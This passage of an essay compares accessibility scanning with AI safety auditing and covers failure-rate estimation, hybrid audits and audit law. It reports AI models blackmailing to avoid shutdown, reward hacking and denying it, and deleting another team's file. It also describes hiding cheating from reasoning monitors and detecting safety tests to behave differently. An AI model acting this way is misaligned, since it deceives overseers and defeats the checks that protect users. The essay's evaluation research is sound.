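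Kaur invented these rates for illustration. Real ones are hard to get because testers have to run the campaign both on models known to have the failure and on models known to be acceptable. AuditBench offers a rough estimate of how often testers catch a failure that is present: its agents succeeded in at most 58% of attempts with any one set of tools. Even if they never raised a false alarm, a clean report would have a ratio of 0.42, which would lower a 50% suspicion to about 30%. On the hardest version of the models, where agents averaged 22%, a clean report would lower the same suspicion only to about 44%.

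### Forecasting failures that the test didn't find

Testers can learn more from a clean result by measuring how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the probability that each prompt will produce a harmful answer, which can be above zero even when every sampled answer is safe. The paper then transforms these probabilities so that the highest ones fall roughly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts. Extending a line through the ten highest predicts how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set is to produce a harmful answer.

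When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were within a factor of ten and 34% were too low. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. Most of these experiments measured the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. The forecasts also covered at most a thousand times as many queries as the test, while popular models answer billions.

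The method assumes the test includes the kinds of prompts that will cause the worst failures. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, built a case where the test usually misses them. They told a model to keep a password secret and made 0.32% of the prompts especially strong attacks. A sample of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a set of 891 has about a 94% chance of containing at least one. When the sample contains none, the line reflects only the weaker prompts and the forecast is too low.

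Schwarzer and Niekum found the same bias with real prompts. They used toxic messages from a public collection of chats to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. To correct this, they train the model itself to make its failures easier to forecast. This reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments, but only by a factor of about 3 on the toxic messages.

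Angell and colleagues estimate the probabilities for individual prompts more efficiently by making an unsafe copy of the model. Suppose that the copy gives 50 harmful answers in 500 tries, and that the original is 1,000 times less likely to write each of them. Each harmful answer then counts as one-thousandth of a failure, and the estimated rate is:

(50 × 1/1,000) / 500 = 1 in 10,000

Angell and colleagues estimated rates of about that size from 500 samples. With 500 clean answers from the original model, they could only have put an upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate. Their method needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

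One safe answer proves little about how a model will respond to the same prompt again. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked each one once, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when asked each one 10,000 times.

In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) blend a model with a less safe version, measure how often various blends comply with a harmful request, and extend the trend to the original model. This identified which requests the original would occasionally comply with as well as ordinary sampling did, using up to 30 times fewer samples. Identifying those requests is easier than estimating the exact compliance rate, and they tested the method on only one small model. A commenter gave an example of how it could fail. If the unsafe version insults users with one word and the original mostly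 uses another, the blends will reveal little about how often the original insults users.

Methods for estimating the probability of rare failures can also return zero when failures are possible. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) used very small models to study events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that searched for inputs that trigger the event often found none and gave an estimate of exactly zero. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) do without an unsafe copy of the model by shifting effort towards partly written answers that seem likely to end in failure.

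OpenAI has compared its forecasts of misbehaviour with the rates after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had the new model write the next reply in real conversations with an older model, and counted how often 20 types of misbehaviour occurred. Across three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

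The correlation arises partly because some types of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that rates had not changed since the previous model, though they were better for 8 of the 11 types whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The worst forecast was for a model using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

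Even a simulation of one million conversations will probably miss very rare failures. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, the simulation has about a 90% chance of not producing it.

### An expert with a few hundred transcripts

The rule of three applies to people too. If an expert reads 300 randomly chosen transcripts and finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. If the expert recognises only 68% of failures, the average recall in the 2010 accessibility study, the bound rises to about 1.5%. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take at least 30,000 transcripts, or 1,000 hours of reading at two minutes each.

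Kaur counts a hundred prompts as one trial if an expert chooses each based on the model's last reply, so adaptive probing doesn't overcome this limit by adding trials. A second trial would require someone to start again without knowing what the first attempt found.

In the earlier example of a saboteur with 10 incriminating transcripts among 2,100, an expert who read 100 at random would miss all 10 about 61% of the time. Experts can do much better by starting with the transcripts an automated judge scored highest, as Bowman did when he caught all three saboteurs.

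But the 3/n bound doesn't apply when an expert chooses transcripts this way, because the sample isn't random. The value of a clean result then depends on how often the expert would catch a bad model by the same method. Bowman caught three out of three, but someone who catches only 37% of saboteurs would still catch three in a row about 5% of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37). If Bowman's true rate were that low and he never accused a harmless model, a model with a 50% chance of being a saboteur would still have about a 39% chance after he cleared it.

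## How can a system pass its checks and still fail in use?

Running more prompts makes a clean result stronger evidence, but some clean results are misleading however many prompts are run. Developers may have changed the behaviour a check measures without removing the fault behind it. A model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Sometimes the test is sound, but people claim more than it showed.

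### A perfect score for an unusable page

In 2019 the web developer Manuel Matuzović tried to build a page that nobody could use but still got a perfect accessibility score from Lighthouse, the testing tool in Google's Chrome browser. He describes the steps in *Building the most inaccessible site possible with a perfect Lighthouse score*, on matuzo.at. He started with a simple, accessible page that had a heading, a link, some text and a short form, then made it unusable for one group of users after another.

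Lighthouse, an automated checker, gave a score of 100 to a web page that Matuzović had deliberately made inaccessible. He hid the whole page from screen readers with a single attribute. With a few lines of code, he removed the outline that shows keyboard users where they are and disabled every key. He also removed the mouse cursor and made clicks do nothing. For people who use high contrast mode in Windows, he gave the text the same colour as the background. He then made the page 97% transparent for everyone.

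Lighthouse later began to catch two of these tricks, but Matuzović found a way around both. When Lighthouse flagged the faint text, he used a different styling command to get the same effect.

The other workaround is more worrying, because an honest developer could use it by accident. Lighthouse correctly flagged that the content hidden from screen readers included links and form fields that people could still reach with the Tab key. The proper repair is to stop hiding the content. Matuzović instead put the links and fields out of reach of the Tab key, which satisfied the rule but made the page worse. In a talk of the same name, published by Conffab, his score falls to 95 and returns to 100 after a similar change.

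Lighthouse uses only some of axe's rules, and Matuzović chose it because it was the least strict tool. But the fuller axe extension reported only one problem with the finished page, which was that it had no way to skip repeated content.

Nobody builds a page like this for a real customer, so the experiment shows what a perfect score can hide but not how often that happens. In everyday work, a scanner might flag an image for missing alt text, and a busy developer might paste in the file name. The warning may go away, but a blind visitor now hears "picture.png" instead of a description of the image.

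Even honest repairs change how the next scan should be interpreted. Suppose a site has 100 faults and a scanner finds 40 of them. If the developers repair only those 40, the next scan will report no faults, although 60 remain. The scanner's recall on that site has fallen from 40% to zero, even though the scanner hasn't changed. HTTP Archive cites Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target, and recommends treating a Lighthouse score as a starting point.

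### Training a model on its own test

AI developers can do the same thing on a larger scale, by training a model on examples that resemble the test.

One of Anthropic's safety tests puts a model in a fictional dilemma where it can achieve its goal by doing something clearly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that avoided the wrongdoing. Training on about 10,000 examples lowered its misbehaviour rate from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with a larger set.

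Training on dilemmas like those in the test nearly eliminated misbehaviour on that test but did not reduce it on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

They then tried training on conversations in which the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. This material was much less like the test, and there was far less of it (3 million tokens, or pieces of words, compared with 85 million). It lowered the test rate just as much, and the resulting model also did better on an older version of Anthropic's broader automated assessment. The two models therefore had roughly the same excellent test score, but only one had improved much outside the test. Someone who saw only the test scores could not have told the models apart, even if the test had contained many more dilemmas.

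Some evidence also comes from released models. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the artificial dilemmas, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which never had that training. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments because the two models' training also differed in other ways.

A test that developers have trained against can still be useful if someone keeps writing new scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further kinds of failure in leading models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. A good score on the older blackmail scenario would not have ruled these out.

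### Cheating, and not mentioning it

A model can also pass a check by reward hacking, which means finding a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without properly doing the job. Gray Swan tests for this with 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. A grader that measured only the free space would have passed it.

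Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

Testers can read the model's written reasoning instead, since models often discuss a shortcut before taking it. Training can easily spoil this evidence, as Google discovered by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small training run, not part of any product, in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning.

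Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, found that words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of cheating that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A rough calculation shows how badly a monitor could go wrong here. Suppose that the 26% rise reflects the true number of cheats, and that there were 100 at the start:

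| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All cheats | 100 | 126 |
| Cheats the reasoning never mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Cheats the reasoning mentioned | 89 | 80 |

A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a 61% improvement even though cheating increased and silent cheating quadrupled. By this estimate, the number of cheats the model mentioned fell by only about a tenth, so it must mostly have used fewer suspicious words when it mentioned them.

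The penalty may not have caused the extra cheating, but it probably caused the model to stop talking about cheating in its reasoning. In a comparable run without a penalty on the reasoning, the amount of talk about cheating stayed roughly constant. Two small runs are too little evidence to tell how strong the effect would be in a full-sized model, but they are a good reason not to penalize any reasoning that testers plan to read.

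### When the model recognises the test

OpenAI says its newer models can often detect when someone is testing them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Researchers call this evaluation awareness. A model that detects a test may give the answer the testers want, then act differently with real users.

*Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a lab called Neo Research found evaluation awareness, the ability to recognize a test, in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones in a few months. DeepSeek's model wrote in its reasoning that its scenario was probably fictional.

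The damage depends on how often a model recognises the test and how much its behaviour changes when it does. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 2% of conversations it takes to be real and 0.1% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 90% of the test conversations, the measured rate is:

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%

If the model believes real users are real, its rate in use is 2%, about seven times its rate in testing. Running a million test conversations would only give a more precise estimate of the rate in testing.

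Now suppose that a new version behaves identically but recognises 99% of the tests:

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 2% ≈ 0.12%

The measured rate has fallen by more than half, but users are no safer. A developer who compares safety scores across versions could easily conclude that the system behaves better when it has only become better at recognising tests.

These figures are invented, and they assume that a model behaves better when it detects a test. It could also behave worse. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories about AI usually go. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a similar scenario when the AI character had a name other than Claude, which fits that explanation. An unrealistic test can therefore overstate a danger as well as understate it. Testers can't tell which has happened just from model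 output saying that the scenario looks fictional, so they have to vary the clues that it is a test and see whether the behaviour changes.

A model may also recognise a test that was described in its training data. Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so later models may have been trained on text about it. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem in most of their experiments by using models whose initial training took place before the scenario was published.

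A model's written reasoning shows only the minimum rate at which it recognises tests. If it writes "this is probably a test" in 20% of conversations, it recognises at least roughly that many, but it may recognise others without mentioning it. The Google run shows that training can teach a model to leave out one kind of remark, and it could also teach a model to leave out remarks about being tested. Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. By Cheng's account, Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at this than any current model, but nobody knew that when it was released because the benchmark that measures this ability did not exist yet.

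Tests run by people can have the same problem. A model sees text and the results of its actions, so an invented company with implausible emails looks just as fake if a human auditor wrote it. Human red teamers also make extreme requests that ordinary users rarely make. But they can notice what looks wrong and repair the scenario halfway through, which is an advantage, though a good auditing agent might learn to do this too.

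Making the test more realistic helps whoever runs it. AIAIAI.FYI advises software developers to give test environments realistic data and tool responses, since inconsistencies can reveal to the model that it is being tested. The simulations that OpenAI used to forecast misbehaviour before release should give fewer clues than invented scenarios, because the new model continues real conversations. But this method works best for things users already do. To find out whether a model would sabotage its developer, testers have to invent most of the situation.

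### Claims that go beyond the check

Even a sound test does harm if people misdescribe its result. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against accessiBe, which sells an "overlay", code that site owners add to their pages to fix accessibility problems automatically. The FTC alleged that accessiBe falsely claimed its product, accessWidget, could make any website comply with WCAG. According to the complaint, the widget failed to make basic parts of some customers' sites compliant, including menus, headings, tables and images.

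The complaint also alleged that accessiBe had presented reviews as independent without disclosing its connections to the reviewers. The company agreed to pay $1 million. The order bars it from claiming, without evidence, that its automated products can make any website compliant. Because accessiBe settled, no court ruled on the allegations.

The important word was "any". An overlay can add a missing label to a form, and a company could truthfully say so. But to promise compliance, the company would need an overlay that also repairs the faults that need judgement. Scanners miss many of those faults, so a clean scan doesn't show that a site complies.

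Overlays also blur the line between repairing a page and passing the check. In its 2024 survey of a million home pages, WebAIM disabled overlays that manipulate the results of its scanner, WAVE, before testing. Home pages with accessiBe averaged 50.5 detected errors, compared with 56.8 for all home pages. That small difference is weak evidence about the product in either direction. Companies that buy an overlay may already take more care over accessibility, and if accessiBe's was among the overlays that WebAIM disabled, the count describes the pages without its repairs. (WebAIM does not list which ones it disabled.)

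WebAIM warns in its survey of home pages, which used its own tool, that "Absence of detected errors does not indicate that a page is accessible or conformant." In 2026, 95.9% of the home pages had at least one detectable WCAG failure. The other 4.1% could still be inaccessible, and WebAIM concludes only that the share of fully compliant pages must be lower than 4.1%.

Matuzović points out that Lighthouse has a similar warning beside its score, along with a list of things to test by hand. People tend to leave out the warning when they post a picture of the green circle showing a score of 100.

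Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's tests of agentic misalignment, which include the blackmail scenario. Kutasov and colleagues describe this as a result on the current tests and say that it does not guarantee safety in every situation. They add that Anthropic's auditing methods can't yet rule out scenarios in which the model would choose to take catastrophic action. Reporting the score as "Claude no longer blackmails people" would turn it into a claim about every situation the model might meet.

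### When passing is still worth something

Passing automated checks is still well worth the effort for most websites. A perfect score can mislead, but hardly any home pages have one. WebAIM reports that the average number of detected errors on a home page rose from 51 in 2025 to 56.1 in 2026.

Most of those errors are also common faults with known fixes. In 2025, 96% of them fell into six types: low-contrast text, missing alt text, unlabelled form fields, empty links, empty buttons and no stated language. WebAIM says that fixing just these would significantly improve accessibility across the web. If a blind customer can't pay because the card number field is unlabelled, a proper label solves the problem, even if the developer added it only to satisfy a scanner.

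Pressure to pass checks may already have done some good. US government (.gov) home pages averaged 19.6 detected errors in 2025, well under half the overall average. WebAIM suggested in its 2024 survey that regulation and support help explain why government and education sites do better. But error counts don't measure whether these sites also do better on the problems scanners miss.

A repair made to pass a check removes a real fault when what the check measures is itself the barrier and the repair changes it for the user. Darkening pale text does this by making the text easier to read. Pasting in a file name as alt text or making a hidden form unreachable with the Tab key can pass the check, but the user still faces the barrier.

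The same distinction applies to AI models, though it is harder to make. Kutasov and colleagues think it is sensible to train a model directly to remove a narrow fault, such as susceptibility to one jailbreak. If the jailbreak stops working, attackers have lost a tool. But they regard blackmail in a fictional dilemma as a symptom of a much broader failure in the model's training, so training away the blackmail may leave the broader failure in place.

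Often nobody knows in advance whether a fault is narrow. Training GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks greatly reduced a real weakness, but the model did less well on some attacks that OpenAI had kept out of the training. OpenAI could see how far the improvement extended only because it had held those attacks back.

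## How should automated checks and expert auditors be combined?

The UK government already combines scanners and experts on a large scale. Public bodies there must by law make their websites accessible, and GDS, the team that built the deliberately inaccessible test page, checks whether they have. Most of the sites it checks get a quick audit that relies heavily on a scanner, and a few get a much longer audit against the whole standard.

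### How the UK monitors public websites

In a simplified audit, an auditor picks a small sample of pages, such as the home page, the contact page and a form, and runs the scanner axe on each one. The auditor verifies the serious errors it reports, then makes a few checks by hand that scanners are bad at, such as moving through each page with the Tab key and enlarging it to 400%. In a detailed audit, the auditor tests more pages against every relevant success criterion, uses a screen reader, and where possible follows at least one service from start to finish.

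GDS compiled lists of public bodies from public data. It picked some of the larger ones at random for detailed audits and put the rest in random order for simplified ones. It also audited a few sites because users had complained. *Accessibility monitoring of public sector websites and mobile apps* gives the results for January 2022 to September 2024:

| | Simplified audits | Detailed audits |
|---|---|---|
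| Websites | 1,151 | 52 |
| Issues found | 26,171 | 2,736 |
| Average per website | 23 | 53 |
| Websites with no issues found | 10 | 0 |

The 10 clean sites may still have accessibility problems. The version of WCAG that GDS used had 50 success criteria at the legal standard. Simplified audits tested 15 of them by whatever method suited each, recorded only what a tool could detect for another 14, and did not actively test 20. The remaining criterion, on captions for live video, is exempt. The alt text criterion is one of the 14, so a logo whose alt text gives the wrong name would pass. The criteria on error messages are among the 20 not actively tested.

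The detailed audits found on average more than twice as many issues as the simplified ones, but they also covered more pages, mostly on the sites of larger organisations, so the averages don't show what share of issues a simplified audit misses. Six of the 52 sites had already had a simplified audit, and comparing the two lists of issues for those six would be more informative, although the sites may have changed between audits.

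The mix of issues is a better clue to what the cheaper, simplified audits miss. Failures of the alt text criterion made up 3.0% of the issues in simplified audits and 6.2% in detailed ones. Keyboard failures, which auditors look for by hand in both, made up 10.8% in simplified audits and 3.7% in detailed ones. Simplified audits would produce this pattern if they overlooked many failures that need judgement, though differences between the sites could also explain some of it.

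The manual part of a simplified audit is short, but it seems to produce a large share of the findings. Five criteria that auditors check by tabbing or zooming account for 42.8% of the issues. Axe may have caught some of these, but judging by Deque's data, it catches very few keyboard or focus order failures. In the previous round, some online forms did very well on automated checks but failed manual ones, according to the Central Digital and Data Office's *Accessibility monitoring of public sector websites and mobile apps 2020-2021* (2021). A few well-chosen manual checks are worth adding to every scan, even for a team that can't afford a full expert audit.

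GDS also saves expert time. It gives a page only a simplified test if the page did well in a recent, thorough audit by the organisation itself. It has reduced the average number of pages in a detailed audit and now checks repeated features more lightly.

After an audit, the organisation normally has 12 weeks to fix the issues found. By the end of the process, organisations had fixed 53% of the issues from simplified audits and 68% of those from detailed ones. The retest covers only the issues in the original report, so passing it doesn't show that the site is accessible. GDS gave 47 sites a second simplified audit, in many cases a year or more after the first, and found issues on 44 of them.

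### A hybrid audit of an AI system

The same division of labour could work for an AI system, with some additions. The procedure below is one reasonable approach, not an established standard. Suppose a company wants to audit a chatbot that gives advice about food and diet.

Chatbots have no equivalent of WCAG, so experts have to begin the audit by writing a threat model. The company might ask doctors and dietitians, along with people from each country where it offers the chatbot. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) suggests a question for each area of testing: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" One answer could be that substitutes the chatbot recommends might poison people who design their own diets. That would cover bromide even if nobody had thought of it.

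Programs then search for problems under each entry in the threat model, as widely as the budget allows. Fixed prompts are good for known problems, auditing agents can follow up on the chatbot's answers, and a trained attacker like GPT-Red can look for ways around its defences. Building these on different models helps reduce shared blind spots. A grader scores every transcript.

The experts read the highest-scoring transcripts first, as Anthropic's reviewer did in the saboteur experiment, and then read a random sample of the rest. Most of the failures that the company will fix come from the high-scoring transcripts. The random sample shows how many failures the grader overlooked. If the experts notice a harm that is missing from the threat model, they add it and the programs search again.

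The random sample can't reveal failures that the search never triggered. To estimate how many the search misses, the company can plant faults. Someone outside the audit team trains ten harmful habits into copies of the chatbot, such as recommending an unsafe dose of a vitamin to anyone who mentions a marathon, and the team audits the copies without being told the habits. If it finds six, its estimated recall on planted faults is 60%, but with so few faults the true figure could be anywhere from 26% to 88%. Its recall on real faults is probably lower, since planted ones tend to be easier to find. The people who choose the habits should not have written the threat model, or the exercise will leave out the same harms the threat model did.

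Finally, the company turns each confirmed failure into a repeatable test, with variations, and runs it on every new version of the chatbot. It should keep some of these tests out of the chatbot's training, as OpenAI did with some of the attacks it used to test GPT-5.6.

### Estimating what the grader missed

Suppose that the programs produce 10,000 transcripts and the grader flags 200 of them. The experts read all 200 and confirm 120 as real failures, so the grader's precision is 60%. They then read 300 of the 9,800 unflagged transcripts, chosen at random, and find 3 failures. If the same 1% rate holds for all 9,800:

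Missed failures: 9,800 × 3/300 = 98

Recall: 120 / (120 + 98) ≈ 55%

Unlike capture-recapture, this method works even if the grader and the experts tend to notice the same failures. Its weakness is that 3 is a small number, and another sample of 300 could easily have contained 1 failure or 6. The usual 95% confidence interval for 3 in 300 leaves a wide range:

| | Failure rate among unflagged transcripts | Missed failures | Recall |
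|---|---|---|---|
| Low end | 0.21% | 20 | 86% |
| Best estimate | 1% | 98 | 55% |
| High end | 2.9% | 284 | 30% |

A grader with 86% recall might be good enough for routine use, while one with 30% misses most failures, and this sample is too small to show which kind this grader is. If the experts read four times as many transcripts and found 12 failures in 1,200, the range would shrink to between about 41% and 70%. At two minutes a transcript, that would take 40 hours instead of 10.

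Even if the sample contained no failures, by the rule of three there could still be as many as 98 missed failures, and recall could be as low as 55%.

Experts also overlook failures, which probably makes the recall estimate too high. Failures that got past the grader are probably subtler than the ones it caught, so experts are likely to overlook a larger share of them. If experts overlooked the same share in both groups, the estimate wouldn't change, because both counts would fall in proportion.

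False alarms can do even more damage. An expert who wrongly marks one in 100 harmless transcripts as a failure would report about three failures in a sample of 300 that contained none. A second expert should therefore recheck every reported failure, mixed with some transcripts the first expert passed, without seeing the first expert's verdicts.

The company can find more failures in the same number of hours by reading more of the transcripts that the grader nearly flagged. Suppose that 800 of the unflagged transcripts have middling scores and 9,000 have low ones, and that the experts read 150 of each. If they find 12 failures among the middling ones, the estimate for that group is 64 failures, and the company has 12 new failures to fix instead of 3. But even if the 150 low-scoring transcripts contain no failures, up to 2% of that group, or 180 transcripts, could still be failures. The company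 therefore still needs a large sample of the low-scoring group to get a useful estimate of recall.

The company needs the experts to read a random sample of unflagged transcripts because flagged ones alone show the grader's precision but not its recall. At two minutes per transcript, the experts confirm 120 failures in under seven hours by reading flagged transcripts, then spend 10 hours on unflagged ones to find 3 more. Reading flagged transcripts is therefore the better use of their time for fixing faults, but dropping the random sample would leave the company unable to estimate how many failures the grader misses.

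### What developers do now

OpenAI's published practice resembles the beginning and end of this procedure. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI's staff usually set the first priorities for testing, and outside experts then refine or broaden them. The company also turns what the experts find into automated tests. For example, red teamers testing GPT-4o found that the model sometimes accidentally imitated the user's voice, and OpenAI then built tests to detect when the model departed from its approved voices.

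Red teamers testing the image generator DALL-E 3 found gaps in areas such as misleading images and pictures of self-harm. OpenAI had GPT-4 write more prompts based on theirs, then used another GPT-4-based program to check that the system refused or adequately rewrote any prompt that broke the rules. This turns a few expert findings into a large test that is easy to repeat. Because the new prompts are variations on those findings, they are better for checking whether a known problem has been fixed than for finding a different one.

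Models can also help earlier in the process. OpenAI has used one to suggest goals for an automated attacker, and rewarded the attacker for successful attacks that differed from its previous ones.

The process Ahmad and colleagues describe doesn't include an estimate of how many failures people and programs both missed, so a developer who followed it would get better tests but wouldn't know what share of failures they catch. Anthropic's experiment with saboteurs came closer to measuring that share, because it tested whether a person reading an agent's transcripts would catch a known fault.

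Practitioners who red teamed 100 generative AI products also favour a mixture. They found that automation increases coverage and human oversight remains indispensable, according to the summary in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026). This is their judgement, and it doesn't show what the best mixture is.

A newer arrangement at OpenAI could produce better evidence about what automated checks miss. In November 2026 the company signed agreements with four outside organisations that will study its models using some of its internal resources. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed. Within the agreed limits, METR sets its own priorities and can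 examine records of what the model did in training, so it could read a random sample of the records that OpenAI's monitors had passed.

### Proposals for independent audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts with access to confidential information verify leading developers' safety and security claims. It recommends that auditors examine the whole company, including its security practices and internal use of models, because a good result for one model can hide risks elsewhere.

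Their proposal divides the work between auditors and automated monitoring according to how quickly things change. Auditors would periodically examine slow-moving matters such as governance, and carry out extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident. Between reviews, automated monitoring would track how the system behaves. Each finding would list its assumptions and lapse when one of them stopped being true. For example, if an audit had covered only the old version of a chatbot, a new model would cancel the result.

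Brundage and colleagues also define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The two highest levels aren't feasible yet, so the near-term goal for the most advanced developers is the second level, which requires more access and less trust in the company's statements.

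In December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

### What Illinois will require

Illinois became the first US state to mandate independent safety audits when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Advocates had also pushed for audits in the two earlier state laws, but MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that neither final law included them.

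The law, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires some developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement applies to developers that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It takes effect for each developer on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

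The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with technical experts in the safety of such models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit, but payment can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published under the Act. To protect secrets, the developer can require the auditor to read this material on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking.

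The auditor must then report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, recommend improvements, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The report must also describe the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

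But this audit may involve little or no testing of the model, whereas UK accessibility auditors test websites directly. The Act requires developers to write, publish and follow their own framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the auditor checks whether they have complied. The Act sets no minimum for how many failures a developer's tests must catch, so a developer could promise only a weak test in its framework, run that test, and comply with the framework. A demanding auditor might still ask for an estimate of the test's recall when assessing internal controls.

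The audits also cover only catastrophic risks, meaning those that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving, for example, a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Separate incidents in which a chatbot led individual users to poison themselves with bromide would be out of scope.

Annual audits are also infrequent for systems that change so often. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Automated tests between audits can catch known failures that return, and an unexpected change in the test results is a good reason to call the experts back early.

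### Access and independence

GDS decides which websites to audit, and it doesn't warn organisations before a simplified audit. AI developers have far more influence over the people who examine them. To limit this, Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They also want auditors to depend less on payment from the companies they audit. The Illinois law bans financial interests and payment that depends on the audit's result, but it lets the developer choose and pay its own auditor.

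OpenAI and Anthropic have also sought control over what auditors publish, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), which relays a Reuters report on the negotiations. Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts as a way to protect confidential information.

Under its November agreement with Apollo Research, which will test whether models could secretly work against their developers, OpenAI can ask for the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level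 access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

In a hybrid audit, the auditor most needs access to the transcripts that the developer's own checks passed. If the developer hands over only flagged transcripts, or picks the random sample itself, the auditor cannot reliably estimate the checks' recall. A contract could fix this at little cost by letting the auditor draw the sample and, if the transcripts are sensitive, read it on the developer's premises.

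### Handing more of the reading to agents

Expert reading is expensive, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that smaller organisations may not be able to afford extensive external red teaming. It can also harm the people who do it, since some transcripts are disturbing. As models get better at specialised work, fewer people know enough to judge whether an answer is dangerous. These are reasons to give agents more of the reading as they improve. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that one way to widen access may be to have agents analyse material that a developer considers too sensitive to show to outsiders.

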